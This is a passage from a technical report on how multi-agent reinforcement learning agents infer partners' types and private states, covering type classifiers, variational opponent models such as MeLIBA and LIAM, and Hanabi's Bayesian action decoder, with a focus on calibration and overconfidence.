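Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of two types assigns probability 0.80 to a type that makes up only 10% of real partners. Scaling each probability by the type's real frequency over its training frequency gives 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.16 for this type and 0.20 × 0.90 / 0.50 = 0.36 for the other. The corrected belief is 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31, so the agent should favour the other type. The correction matters less as evidence accumulates. After five cooperations in the repeated game, it would lower a belief of 0.996 only to 0.96.

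The correction starts from the network's output, so it carries over any errors there. It assumes that each type still behaves as it did in training, and it can't recover a type that training never included. It also needs explicit type probabilities, which a policy trained with RL² doesn't output, so its designer would have to retrain it on the new mix of types.

A designer who doesn't know the new type frequencies can still detect a change by checking whether the average belief over many partners has moved away from the prior. For an exact posterior, the two are equal when partners come from the training mix. In the repeated game, the average belief after one round that the partner is a reciprocator is 0.50 on the training mix, but 0.35 if only 10% of partners are reciprocators. It stays well above 0.10 because one round of evidence is too weak to overcome the old prior.

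### Why softmax gives no warning

No reweighting helps with histories that hardly ever occurred in training. The log-loss formula weights each history's divergence by how often that history occurs, so the network can be completely wrong about a history that occurs once in a million games with almost no increase in its loss. Its output for such a history depends on how it extrapolates from other histories.

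The softmax output doesn't show whether the network has seen similar histories in training, because it depends only on the differences between scores. With two types, a difference of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99, whether it comes from thousands of similar training games or from extrapolation. The probabilities of the types always add up to one, and no output represents "unfamiliar".

Exact Bayesian beliefs also don't show whether any of the types explains the history well. If two types with equal priors give a history probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the belief in the first type is 0.99. The belief is also 0.99 if the probabilities are one in a million and one in a hundred million. An exact observer could still notice that the second history is very improbable under both types, because it computes those probabilities, but a classifier outputs only the final belief. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality*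 (2022) describes, agents trained to be Bayes-optimal therefore act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty. In simple decision problems, the paper's modified training methods made agents respond to their own lack of knowledge.

### Classifiers in games with several agents

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent type classifier for an agent that joins an existing team, can see only a small area around itself, and never observes its teammates' actions directly. The classifier estimates which of several known teams and tasks the agent is dealing with. The agent has a separately trained policy for each possibility and averages the policies' action probabilities, weighted by its belief over the possibilities.

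The tests used foraging and predator–prey games on grids with up to 970,200 states. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the teammate that the agent replaces scores 1, one version of RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in ten of twelve settings, and another did so in eleven. But the random policy is so slow that large differences in speed look small on this scale. In one predator–prey setting, where the agent knew its team but had to identify the task, it scored 0.85 while taking 79 steps on average, compared with 12 for the original teammate and 18 for a similarly trained agent that was told the task.

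The belief in the correct team or task rose during the games and was the highest by the end in every setting. However, Ribeiro and colleagues do not report calibration error, and their training data give reason to suspect overconfidence. They collected the training games for each team with the policy trained for that team, so the classifier could identify the team from the agent's own actions, which are part of its input. When the system is in use, those actions come from the averaged policy and carry no information about the team.

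Suppose that in training runs of the repeated game, the observer cooperates in the first round with 90% of reciprocators and 10% of opportunists. A classifier trained on these games would learn to assign probability 0.9 to the reciprocator type whenever the observer cooperates, before the other agent has done anything. An agent using this classifier could act on a slight suspicion, treat its own action as evidence, and become more confident. This is worse than covariate shift because the correct answer for a given history has changed since training.

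*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) avoids this problem by pairing opponents with many different policies in the training data. In its game, two pursuers chase an evader whose *level* is unknown. A level-0 evader follows a preset strategy, and each higher-level evader is trained to beat pursuers one level below it. A classifier estimates the evader's level from the history, and the pursuers switch to the policy trained against the most likely level.

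A classifier trained on games between fixed pairs of policies became less accurate after about five time steps, although it had more evidence by then. The likely cause is covariate shift, since its outputs made the pursuers switch policies mid-game, which never happened in training. Kalanther and colleagues repeatedly retrained the classifier on the histories produced by using it, labelled with the true level. The retrained classifier was consistently more accurate, and its accuracy generally rose over the game. In the log-loss formula, retraining moves the weight to the histories that the agent encounters.

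A third system skipped classification and learned from reward which policy to use at each moment. Its return was 11.2% higher than that of the system with the retrained classifier and 19.8% higher than that of the system with the original one. These results provide little evidence about calibration, which the study does not measure. The classifier-based systems used only the most likely level, so they would have ignored some of the information in even perfect probabilities.

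*Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen, 2019) compared a recurrent policy with an explicit Bayesian belief in a game where the opponent is either an ally or an enemy. The agent gains 10 points for tagging an enemy but loses 20 for tagging an ally. One agent updated its belief with Bayes' rule, using a model of each type distilled from an ensemble of trained opponent policies. The other was an LSTM that chose actions directly from the history.

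| Agent | Opponents in training | Reward in training | Reward against new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief | optimised ensemble | −13.2 | −14.4 |
| LSTM | optimised ensemble | −16.5 | −17.7 |
| Explicit belief | single model | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| LSTM | single model | −17.2 | −16.8 |

The explicit belief did better in both cases, but its advantage against new opponents was 3.3 points with the ensemble and only 0.3 without it. With a single opponent model, it had the highest training reward of all but lost most of its lead against new opponents, so an exact update is of limited use if the opponent model is too narrow.

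The comparison also doesn't show that Bayes' rule beats a recurrent classifier. Shen's LSTM had no type labels and learned from the actual rewards, whereas the other agent learned from rewards averaged over its belief, which are less noisy. The explicit belief wasn't fully exact either, because Shen merged each type's ensemble into one average policy. If half of a type's policies always play A and the other half always play B, the average policy plays each with equal probability at every step. An observer using that average could never distinguish this type from one that picks at random each step, even after a long run of As.

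## Variational encoders: a distribution over a learned type

Unlike a type classifier, a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) doesn't need a list of types or games labelled with them. It learns its own description of the other agent, a vector z called the latent type, and outputs a probability distribution over z. It isn't obvious what the uncertainty in this distribution is about, even though the distribution looks like a belief.

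### The evidence lower bound

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes the history h and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of z, which define a Gaussian q(z | h). The decoder takes z and the current state s and outputs a probability for each action of the other agent. During training, the program draws a z from q and updates both networks based on how well the decoder predicts the other agent's actions.

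Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each coordinate of z a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed actions a averaged over this prior, but that means integrating over every possible z. VAEs instead maximise a quantity that is never larger, the *evidence lower bound*:

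ln p(a | s) ≥ E_q [ ln p(a | s, z) ] − KL( q(z | h) ‖ p(z) )

The first term on the right is the average log probability of the actions when z comes from the encoder. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the prior, which penalises the encoder for moving away from the distribution it would output with no evidence.

The bound follows from writing the average over the prior as an average over q of p(a | s, z) × p(z) / q(z | h). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives the right-hand side. If the history contains the same actions that the decoder predicts, the two sides differ by exactly KL( q(z | h) ‖ p(z | a, s) ). For a fixed decoder, raising the bound therefore moves the encoder's output towards the posterior. That posterior is computed from the learned decoder and the assumed prior, so any errors in them affect it.

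With one coordinate, the penalty for a belief N(μ, σ²) is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A belief with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2 therefore has a penalty of 2.25. If it raises the probability of each of ten actions from 0.5 to 0.9, the log-likelihood increases by 10 × ln 1.8, or 5.9, which outweighs the penalty. With only two such actions, the increase is 1.2, so a vaguer belief may be better.

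### MeLIBA

MeLIBA, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, combines a VAE with a policy that acts on the VAE's output. It describes each other agent by two latent variables. The permanent one, m, stays fixed throughout a game and represents lasting habits. The temporal one, mₜ, can change at every step and might, for example, count how often the observer has cooperated. Rabinowitz and colleagues had earlier made a similar division between an agent's character and its mental state, but their network only watched other agents.

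At each step, MeLIBA works as follows:

1. A recurrent encoder reads the latest state, actions and reward. Its earlier layers output a mean and variance for m, and its deeper layers do the same for mₜ.
2. The policy receives the state together with all the means and variances, and chooses an action.
3. During training, a recurrent decoder takes a sample of m and mₜ and predicts the other agent's actions for the rest of the game.

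The bound at step t is

ln p(future actions | sₜ) ≥ E_q [ ln p(future actions | sₜ, m, mₜ) ] − KL( q(m, mₜ | hₜ) ‖ q(m, mₜ | hₜ₋₁) )

The prior is the belief from the previous step, as in a Bayesian update, so the penalty discourages sudden changes in belief. Only the belief at the start of the game has N(0, 1) as its prior. Zintgraf and colleagues alternate between training the VAE on this bound and training the policy on reward, and they don't let the reward change the encoder. Because the policy receives the variance, it can in principle learn to explore while the variance is high and to exploit the other agent once the variance is low.

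### LIOM and the use of samples

Zintgraf and colleagues compare MeLIBA with Papoudakis and Albrecht's approach, which they call LIOM. LIOM's policy receives a single random draw from the encoder's Gaussian instead of the mean and variance. Suppose one belief is vague, N(0, 1), and another is confident, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.05. A draw of 1.2 could come from either, so the policy has to respond to that draw in the same way whichever belief produced it, even if the encoder has estimated the uncertainty perfectly.

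Papoudakis and Albrecht built two encoders. One reads the opponent's observations and actions, and the other reads only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. They also train the second encoder to increase the agent's reward, so its Gaussian is not purely an approximation to a posterior.

In each of four small simulated environments, they trained both versions against five opponents and tested them against five others. The version with access to the opponent's information earned more reward against the training opponents in every environment. It did poorly against new opponents in two environments where agents must interpret messages about colours and each opponent uses its own code.

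Papoudakis and Albrecht also estimated how much information the beliefs carry about which of the five training opponents is present. Perfect identification would give ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Their estimates for the two versions ranged from 0.70 to 1.39 and did not vary consistently with the rewards. These estimates don't show whether the variances are calibrated, because a belief can carry a lot of information about the opponent and still be far too narrow.

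### Chicken and Treasure Hunt

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Both get 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The opponent is one of three types of tit-for-tat player, which swerve after the observer has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. Each game lasts 13 rounds. The best strategy is to swerve until the opponent does, which reveals its type. The observer then swerves only as often as needed to make the opponent swerve, and goes straight when it does.

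MeLIBA learned this strategy. The standard deviation of its permanent latent was high at the start of a game and fell as the opponent revealed its type, while the mean moved to a different value for each of the three types. The temporal latent tracked the number of swerves.

This is the right pattern, but the test is easy. The opponents are deterministic, so if the observer keeps swerving, the exact posterior can take only three forms: all three types equally likely, the two slower types equally likely, or certainty about the type. Zintgraf and colleagues do not compare MeLIBA's belief with these probabilities.

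LIOM performed badly in Chicken for two possible reasons. Its decoder has no memory, so it can't represent an opponent that counts swerves, and its policy receives noisy samples. A reduced version of MeLIBA, called MeLIBA-m, helps to separate them. It has only the permanent latent and a decoder without memory, but its policy still receives the mean and variance. MeLIBA-m did much better than LIOM but also failed to solve the game, so both problems seem to matter. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the random samples made training unstable. The samples could also have left the policy unable to weigh uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. LIOM improved somewhat with a ten-dimensional latent, or when the reward also trained the encoder.

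In the second game, Treasure Hunt, two agents on a 10 × 10 grid collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. The partner either collects only one of two colours or alternates between them, and the agent does best by collecting what the partner leaves. The table shows average returns over three training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | What the policy receives besides the state | Return |
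|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | mean and variance of both latents | 10.1 ± 0.1 |
| MeLIBA-m | mean and variance of the permanent latent | 10.0 ± 0.2 |
| LIOM | one sample | 10.2 ± 0.05 |
| RL² | hidden state of a recurrent network | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| Average policy | nothing | 1.3 ± 0.9 |

Sampling made no significant difference here. One likely reason is that a partner's preference becomes clear after a few coins, so little uncertainty remains for most of the 100 steps. RL², which learns from reward alone, did clearly worse than MeLIBA, although it had matched MeLIBA in Chicken. A probe identified the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's latents but less well from RL²'s hidden state, so predicting the partner's actions seems to have helped MeLIBA's encoder learn about types.

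In both games, the test opponents came from the same three hand-coded types as the training opponents. The results therefore show that MeLIBA can distinguish familiar types, but not how its variance responds to unfamiliar ones.

### What the variance means

Most VAEs of this kind use a diagonal Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has its own variance. Such a belief has a single peak, so it can't represent two separate candidate types.

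Suppose the history leaves two types equally likely, and the decoder places one at z = −3 and the other at z = 3, each with standard deviation 0.5. A Gaussian that covers only one of the peaks has twice the posterior's density there, so its divergence from the posterior is ln 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian with the posterior's overall mean and variance would be centred on 0 with standard deviation 3.04. It puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none, and its divergence is about 5.8. Training on the bound therefore favours the narrow Gaussian, which is an overconfident collapse onto one of two equally likely types. (The reverse divergence, KL( posterior ‖ q ), would favour the wide one.)

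This calculation assumes a fixed decoder, but in practice the decoder learns together with the encoder. The two networks can learn to use a region around z = 0 to represent "not yet known", where the decoder predicts the average of the two types' actions. A narrow Gaussian in that region is not overconfident, because its position represents the uncertainty. If the decoder has no memory, though, this solution wrongly treats a fixed but unknown habit as random play, as Shen's averaged policies do.

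The variance also has no fixed scale. If the encoder multiplies every z by ten and the decoder divides by ten, the predictions stay the same but the standard deviations are ten times as large. A fixed N(0, 1) prior limits this rescaling. In MeLIBA, only the first belief has that prior. Each later penalty compares one belief with the next, so rescaling both doesn't change it.

A tester therefore needs the decoder to turn a standard deviation of 0.3 into a probability. They could draw many values of z from the belief, decode each one into action probabilities, and score their average.

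*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem of scale by replacing the Gaussian with a set of yes-or-no variables, each for something the other agent may believe. The encoder outputs a probability for each variable. These probabilities can be checked directly against the true answers if those are available, although the method learns without them. Because the encoder's output treats the variables as independent, it can't represent a belief that two of them are either both true or both false.

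### LIAM

A network can represent uncertainty without outputting a variance. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) presents LIAM, a method in which a recurrent encoder receives only the agent's own observations and actions and outputs a single vector. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from that vector. The decoder is not needed after training, so the agent can play without access to the other agent's information.

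Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three environments, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents, used in both training and evaluation. LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version given the other agents' observations and actions than to those of a recurrent policy that didn't model the other agents. LIAM also beat a type classifier trained on the identities of the ten policies. The classifier came close to LIAM in a communication game where the policies were clearly distinct, but couldn't separate the policies in the other two environments.

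One episode of that game shows a belief changing. The agent is red and has to go to the red landmark, but only its partner can see the agent's colour. The decoder's reconstruction of the partner's observation includes a value for each of the three colours, all close to 0.3 at the start. By step 7 the value for blue is the highest and the agent heads for the blue landmark. After about ten steps of sending messages and watching the partner's reactions, it turns towards the red one.

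The colour here is a private state rather than a type, and the three values needn't add up to one. They are still close to probabilities, because LIAM trains them with squared error, as in the Brier score. Papoudakis and colleagues report that the highest value is correct over 90% of the time after ten steps, but not how often the colour is blue when the value for blue is 0.7. A single wrong belief isn't enough to show overconfidence.

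### Overconfidence from the training objective

MeLIBA's training differs from standard VAE training in two ways that could make its beliefs too confident. One is that the encoder sees the past while the decoder predicts the future. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists other sequence models whose encoders see only part of the data. In this case the best belief under the bound is no longer the posterior given the past. For a fixed decoder it is proportional to

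p(z) × exp( E [ ln p(future actions | z) ] )

where the average is over the futures that could follow the observed history.

Suppose one type plays A with probability 0.9 in each round, the other plays A with probability 0.1, and both are equally likely at first. After a single A, the exact belief in the first type is 0.9. The belief that maximises the bound depends on how many future actions the decoder must predict. It is 0.80 for one action, 0.94 for two and 0.999 for five. Predicting more actions increases the loss from a wrong guess, but it also increases the loss from a mixed belief. The second effect outweighs the first because the penalty for committing to one type stays below ln 2.

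The other difference is the weight on the divergence penalty, usually written β. The bound holds as stated for β = 1, but Zintgraf and colleagues set β to 0.05. In a standard VAE with a fixed decoder, the best belief for a given β is proportional to p(z) × p(a | s, z)^(1/β), so with β = 0.05 every action counts 20 times. In the repeated game with reciprocators and opportunists, one cooperation should give odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the reciprocator, but counting it 20 times gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1.

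The real effect may be much smaller. The decoder adapts during training, the belief has to be Gaussian, and the effective weight depends on whether the program sums or averages the log probabilities of the actions. Still, both calculations suggest that such an encoder's variance will not be calibrated unless something else corrects it.

### Posterior collapse

A larger β has the opposite effect. With β = 4, the same cooperation would raise the belief in the reciprocator only from 0.50 to 0.57. If the penalty outweighs what z adds to the predictions, the optimal encoder always returns the prior, an outcome called posterior collapse.

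Posterior collapse can also happen if the decoder receives the history as input, even with β = 1. Using z then brings no gain, and it brings a small loss because the encoder's belief is never exactly the posterior. The problem is worse early in training, when the encoder's output is random. The decoder may learn to ignore that output, and the encoder then gets no training signal to make it more informative.

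There are several remedies:

- **Lower the penalty.** Designers can use a small β throughout, as in MeLIBA, or start with β near zero and raise it during training. A permanently small β risks overconfidence, as described above.
- **Restrict the decoder.** A decoder without memory has to rely on z for anything that depends on the type. The cost is that it misrepresents opponents whose behaviour depends on the past, as in Chicken.
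- **Reward separation.** Papoudakis and Albrecht add a term that pulls together the latents from two games with the same opponent and pushes away the latent from a game with another. It raised returns in two of their four environments, against both familiar and new opponents. But the term pushes the latents apart whether or not the histories contain enough evidence to distinguish the opponents, so it could also cause overconfidence.

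The evidence for such problems in agent modelling is limited. Papoudakis and colleagues built a variational version of LIAM, in which the prior for each step is a learned function of the previous latent. It received less reward than ordinary LIAM in the communication game. They believe the divergence penalty was too restrictive and left the latents with too little information. However, models with a smaller penalty weight or a different measure of distance did not improve much on ordinary LIAM, so the penalty's strength may not be the whole explanation.

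### The amortisation gap

For any single history, a program could search directly for the Gaussian that best fits the posterior. This is slow, because the search has to start again after every move. An encoder spreads, or *amortises*, the cost by learning one function for all histories, and its answer for a particular history is usually somewhat worse than the result of a search. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error into two parts:

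KL( encoder's belief ‖ posterior ) = approximation gap + amortisation gap

The approximation gap is the divergence of the best Gaussian from the posterior. In the example with two equally likely types, it is about ln 2. The *amortisation gap* is the extra divergence that results when the encoder outputs a Gaussian other than the best one. A more flexible family of distributions reduces the approximation gap, and a better encoder reduces the amortisation gap.

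*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps on images. Each accounted for nearly half of the error on handwritten digits. The amortisation gap was the larger one on pictures of clothing, and much larger on small colour photographs. A bigger encoder reduced the amortisation gap. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalises worse, and recommends restricting its capacity.

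Encoder error matters most for unfamiliar opponents. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) studied a VAE that did worse on new images of digits than on its training images. Most of the difference came from the encoder and only a little from the decoder. If the same holds for agents, the decoder may be able to predict a new opponent quite well from some z that the encoder fails to find. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the belief is too narrow or too wide, since either error increases the divergence.

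One remedy is to start from the encoder's answer and improve it with a few steps of search, as the tutorial describes. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) also discusses searching separately for each example, which removes the encoder's error but requires a lot of computation.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) drops the encoder when the agent meets a new partner, because its output can be unreliable on unfamiliar histories. The method, TALENTS, trains a VAE on the games of a population of agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It then groups the latent vectors into clusters, which serve as types. During play, the decoder predicts the partner's next action for each cluster, and the weight of the cluster changes according to

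w ← w × p(observed action | cluster)^η

followed by rescaling. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. The method then takes a share α of the total weight and distributes it equally among the K clusters, so that no weight can fall below α / K. With four clusters and α = 0.1, for example, no cluster has less than 0.025 or more than 0.925.

This lower limit lets the belief recover if the partner changes. In one test, the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to update its belief for the new partner and earned less in the second half. The weights are probabilities over a short list of types, so researchers could test their calibration far more easily than that of a Gaussian. The agent doesn't use them as probabilities, though, since it acts only on the cluster with the largest weight.

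*Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for social dilemmas that keeps the Gaussian encoder and, like LIOM, uses a single sample. Its decoder predicts how the other player would respond to each action the agent is considering. The divergence penalty compares each belief with a Gaussian of fixed width, centred on the previous sample. This pulls the belief back to the fixed width at every step, whereas in a Bayesian update a narrow belief stays narrow when no new evidence arrives. The belief's variance therefore can't be read as a record of the evidence so far.

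*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIX, a method that models opponents without a distribution. MIX has four encoders, which learn to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how to weight their outputs for the task. The paper also retests MeLIBA and LIAM. In predator–prey and foraging games, all methods generally earned lower returns against new opponents. In the predator–prey game, MeLIBA took 25.6 hours to train, compared with 3.4 for LIAM and 4.3 for MIX.

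The studies of MeLIBA, LIOM, LIAM and these three newer methods measure returns, prediction accuracy or information about the opponent's identity, but not calibration.

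## Public beliefs in Hanabi: the Bayesian action decoder

Foerster and colleagues developed the Bayesian action decoder (BAD) and tested it on Hanabi. BAD infers a private state, the cards in the players' hands, whereas the encoders described so far infer the other agent's type. It computes this belief with an explicit version of Bayes' rule and uses a neural network only to choose actions, so the belief's assumptions about the partner are easy to see.

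### A belief that all players share

The effect of a hint in Hanabi depends on what the partner already believes about his own cards, so predicting it requires a model of that belief. This leads to the same regress as in Harsanyi's games. A *public belief* avoids the regress. It is a probability distribution over all private states, given only what everyone has seen. In two-player Hanabi it covers the ten cards in the two hands, because each of these cards is visible to only one player. It uses the hints, the discards, the stacks and all past actions, but not what either player sees in the other's hand. Both players therefore compute the same distribution, and each knows what the other has computed.

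A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the cards she sees in her partner's hand. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solved this problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to every private observation she might have, and the player applies it to what she actually sees. They prove that a coordinator can achieve exactly what the players could achieve with strategies of their own. The players don't need a real coordinator, because each of them can work out the same prescriptions.

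It also makes the search for a good strategy easier. In one of their examples, two controllers share one binary signal, each also receives a private binary signal, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

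### How the decoder updates the belief

In BAD, a neural network called the public agent plays the part of the coordinator. Each turn has three steps:

1. The public agent receives the public belief and the visible facts of the game. It picks a deterministic map from every possible private observation to an action.
2. The player whose turn it is looks at her partner's hand and takes the action that the map gives for it.
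3. Both players see the action and rule out all hands for which the map would have given a different one.

For the third step, both players need to know the whole map from hands to actions. The network outputs action probabilities for each possible hand, and the players use a random seed, shared before the game, to turn these into one fixed action per hand.

Let x be a hand that the acting player might be looking at, b(x) its probability under the public belief, m the map and a the observed action. The update is

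b′(x) ∝ b(x) × 1[ m(x) = a ]

where the last factor is 1 if the map gives action a for hand x, and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier update over private states, with action probabilities that can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose four hands are possible, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their red cards are in the same positions, so the literal content of a red hint doesn't distinguish them. The map assigns "hint red" to the first two hands and "discard" to the other two. After a red hint, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the map had assigned "hint red" to all four hands, the hint would have left the probabilities unchanged. The information in an action therefore depends on what the player would have done with other hands.

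The deterministic map also helps with training. An agent has to try different actions to find good ones, but a random action reveals little about the hand. With BAD, the players try a whole map together, and both know which map it is, so each action stays informative.

### Approximations for a full deck

At the start of a two-player game there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, far too many for an exact update. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus track a similar belief exactly, but this is feasible only when a program can enumerate the possibilities. BAD instead keeps a separate distribution for each of the ten cards. The probability that position i holds a card of identity c (such as green 3) is

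bᵢ(c) ∝ Nᵢ(c) × Hᵢ(c) × Lᵢ(c)

- Nᵢ(c) is the number of copies of c that are not yet public, minus the number that the belief expects in the other positions. If another position almost certainly holds the only green 5, this factor is close to zero for green 5.
- Hᵢ(c) is 1 if the hints so far allow c in this position, and 0 if they don't.
- Lᵢ(c) is the probability of the players' past actions if position i holds c.

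Only the last factor depends on conventions. To estimate it, the program draws complete hands from the current belief. Among the hands with c in position i, it calculates the share for which the map gives the observed action, then multiplies Lᵢ(c) by that share. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Because the cards in a hand are drawn independently, some hands contain more copies of a card than the deck does, so in training the program draws five times as many hands as it needs and keeps the first 3,000 legal ones.

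Finally, the program mixes the result with a belief that leaves out L and so ignores conventions:

final belief = 0.99 × belief with conventions + 0.01 × belief without conventions

Foerster and colleagues added the second term for stability and found that a share of 10% also worked. With a 1% share, every card identity keeps at least a hundredth of the probability it would have from hints and card counts alone, so an update that wrongly excludes the true card can't reduce its probability to zero.

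The separate distributions can't represent dependence between cards. Suppose two cards are each playable with probability 0.3, independently, and the map gives a particular hint only if exactly one of them is playable. After the hint, each card is playable with probability 0.5, and the per-card beliefs are correct. But multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both cards are playable and a 25% chance that neither is, though both cases are impossible. A reliability diagram for single cards would not show this error.

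*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) presents CAPI, a successor to BAD that it describes as "more correct and less scalable". CAPI solves small games that are hard for other learning methods. The paper leaves open how to combine this ability with BAD's performance on large games.

### Results in self-play

The BAD agent averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 two-player games, the best published result at the time, and achieved a perfect 25 in 58.6% of them. These figures use a scoring method that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life; under the published rules, the agent averaged 23.92. The best hand-coded program, FireFlower, had scored 23.37 with the more generous method. Foerster and colleagues also trained a recurrent network that received the belief without conventions and had to learn any further inferences itself. It scored 23.919, so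 the explicit update added about a quarter of a point.

They also measured the log loss of the belief about each card, which they call cross entropy. The loss was about 40% lower for BAD's belief than for a belief based only on hints and card counts. Log loss penalises confident errors, so BAD's belief can't have been badly overconfident on average. But they measured the loss during BAD's own play, with a partner who followed exactly the map that the update assumed. They did not report calibration, or the loss with any other partner.

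Some of the agent's conventions are easy to recognise. A hint of "red" or "yellow" means the partner's newest card is playable, and in over 80% of cases the partner plays that card next. All of the best agents in the study used two colours this way. David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, found less obvious conventions in some of the games. The agent normally discards its newest card. If the partner's newest card is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card, the agent almost always gives a hint to protect it, unless the partner has an obviously safe card to discard. Almost any other action therefore implies the newest card is safe to lose.

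Wu also noticed a mistake near the end of a game that the team was close to winning. One player's hint mainly moved the belief about a card away from the truth, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. This shows that an agent can mislead a partner who shares all its conventions, though one case doesn't show that the belief is miscalibrated.

### Certainty about the partner's type

BAD's belief is about cards, and its update, as mentioned earlier, takes the partner's policy as known. Nayyar and colleagues' formula for the coordinator's belief has the same dependence, since it computes every probability under the strategies that the players have used so far. In this report's terms, the belief about the partner's type puts all its probability on one type. An observer who was unsure would have to average over types:

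P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × P(x | h, θ)

BAD keeps a single term of this sum.

A simplified version of the red hint shows the error this can cause. Based on hints and card counts, the observer's newest card has a 0.3 probability of being playable. By convention, the partner hints red if the card is playable and does something else if it isn't. We assume that the literal content of the hint gives no evidence about whether the card is playable. After a red hint, the belief that accounts for conventions is 1, and BAD's final belief is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993.

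This is fine if the partner follows the convention. But if the partner hints red half the time regardless of the newest card, the hint carries no information and the true probability is still 0.3. BAD's belief is 0.993 in both cases, so in the second it has collapsed to an overconfident value.

Now consider an observer who gives the partner a 70% chance of following the convention and a 30% chance of hinting at random. There are three ways in which a red hint can occur:

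| Partner | Newest card | Probability, including the red hint |
|---|---|---|
| follows the convention | playable | 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.210 |
| hints at random | playable | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045 |
| hints at random | not playable | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 |

The card is playable with probability 0.255 / 0.360, or about 0.71. The hint also lowers the probability that the partner follows the convention, from 0.70 to 0.58, because random partners hint red more often.

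If 70% of partners follow the convention, 0.71 is calibrated. The log loss after a red hint is then 0.60 for this observer and 1.45 for BAD. An observer who ignored the hint and stayed at 0.3 would have a loss of 0.96, so in this population BAD's belief is worse than one that doesn't use the convention. It would be better only if more than about 80% of partners followed the convention.

The absence of a red hint causes a similar error. BAD's belief that the card is playable falls to 0.003, while the correct value for the mixed population is 0.07. The trained agent's habit of protecting the newest card carries the same risk, because with a partner who lacks this habit, the agent would keep inferring that its newest card is safe to discard.

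The 1% share differs from a small prior probability that the partner has no conventions, because evidence doesn't change it. Suppose the observer plays the card after a red hint and it turns out to be unplayable. The convention rules this out, so the observer with two types now knows that the partner hints at random. That observer will ignore the next red hint, but BAD has no variable for the partner's type, so its belief after that hint can be 0.993 again.

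In extreme cases the mismatch becomes obvious. Bard and colleagues describe SmartBot, a hand-coded Hanabi program that assumes every other player uses the same policy it does. With a different partner, SmartBot can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. In an early attempt to pair it with learned agents, it crashed in every game. BAD's update can fail similarly. If the map gives the observed action for none of the sampled hands, all the likelihoods are zero and the belief with conventions is undefined. Usually, however, the map would give a stranger's action for some hand, and the belief moves to that hand without any sign of an error.

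The agent can also choose hints for a belief that its partner doesn't have. A partner with different conventions computes a different belief from the same public events, or none at all, so the "public" belief is no longer shared. To choose well, the agent would have to estimate what the partner believes, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

### What a player has to know about a partner's strategy

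Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, prove a related point in formal logic, using a Hanabi tactic called the *finesse*. In a three-player game, the second player has a playable 1 and the third has the matching 2. The first player points out the 2 to the third player. If the second player knows that the first would do this only when the second holds the 1, she can infer that she has it and play it. The third player can then play the 2, so a single hint leads to two successful plays.

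If the second player doesn't know the first player's strategy, she can't infer anything about her card from his hint, because for all she knows he would give the same hint whatever she holds. For the hint to be safe, the first player also has to know that she knows his strategy, since otherwise he can't be sure that she will play the 1. BAD assumes all such levels of knowledge.

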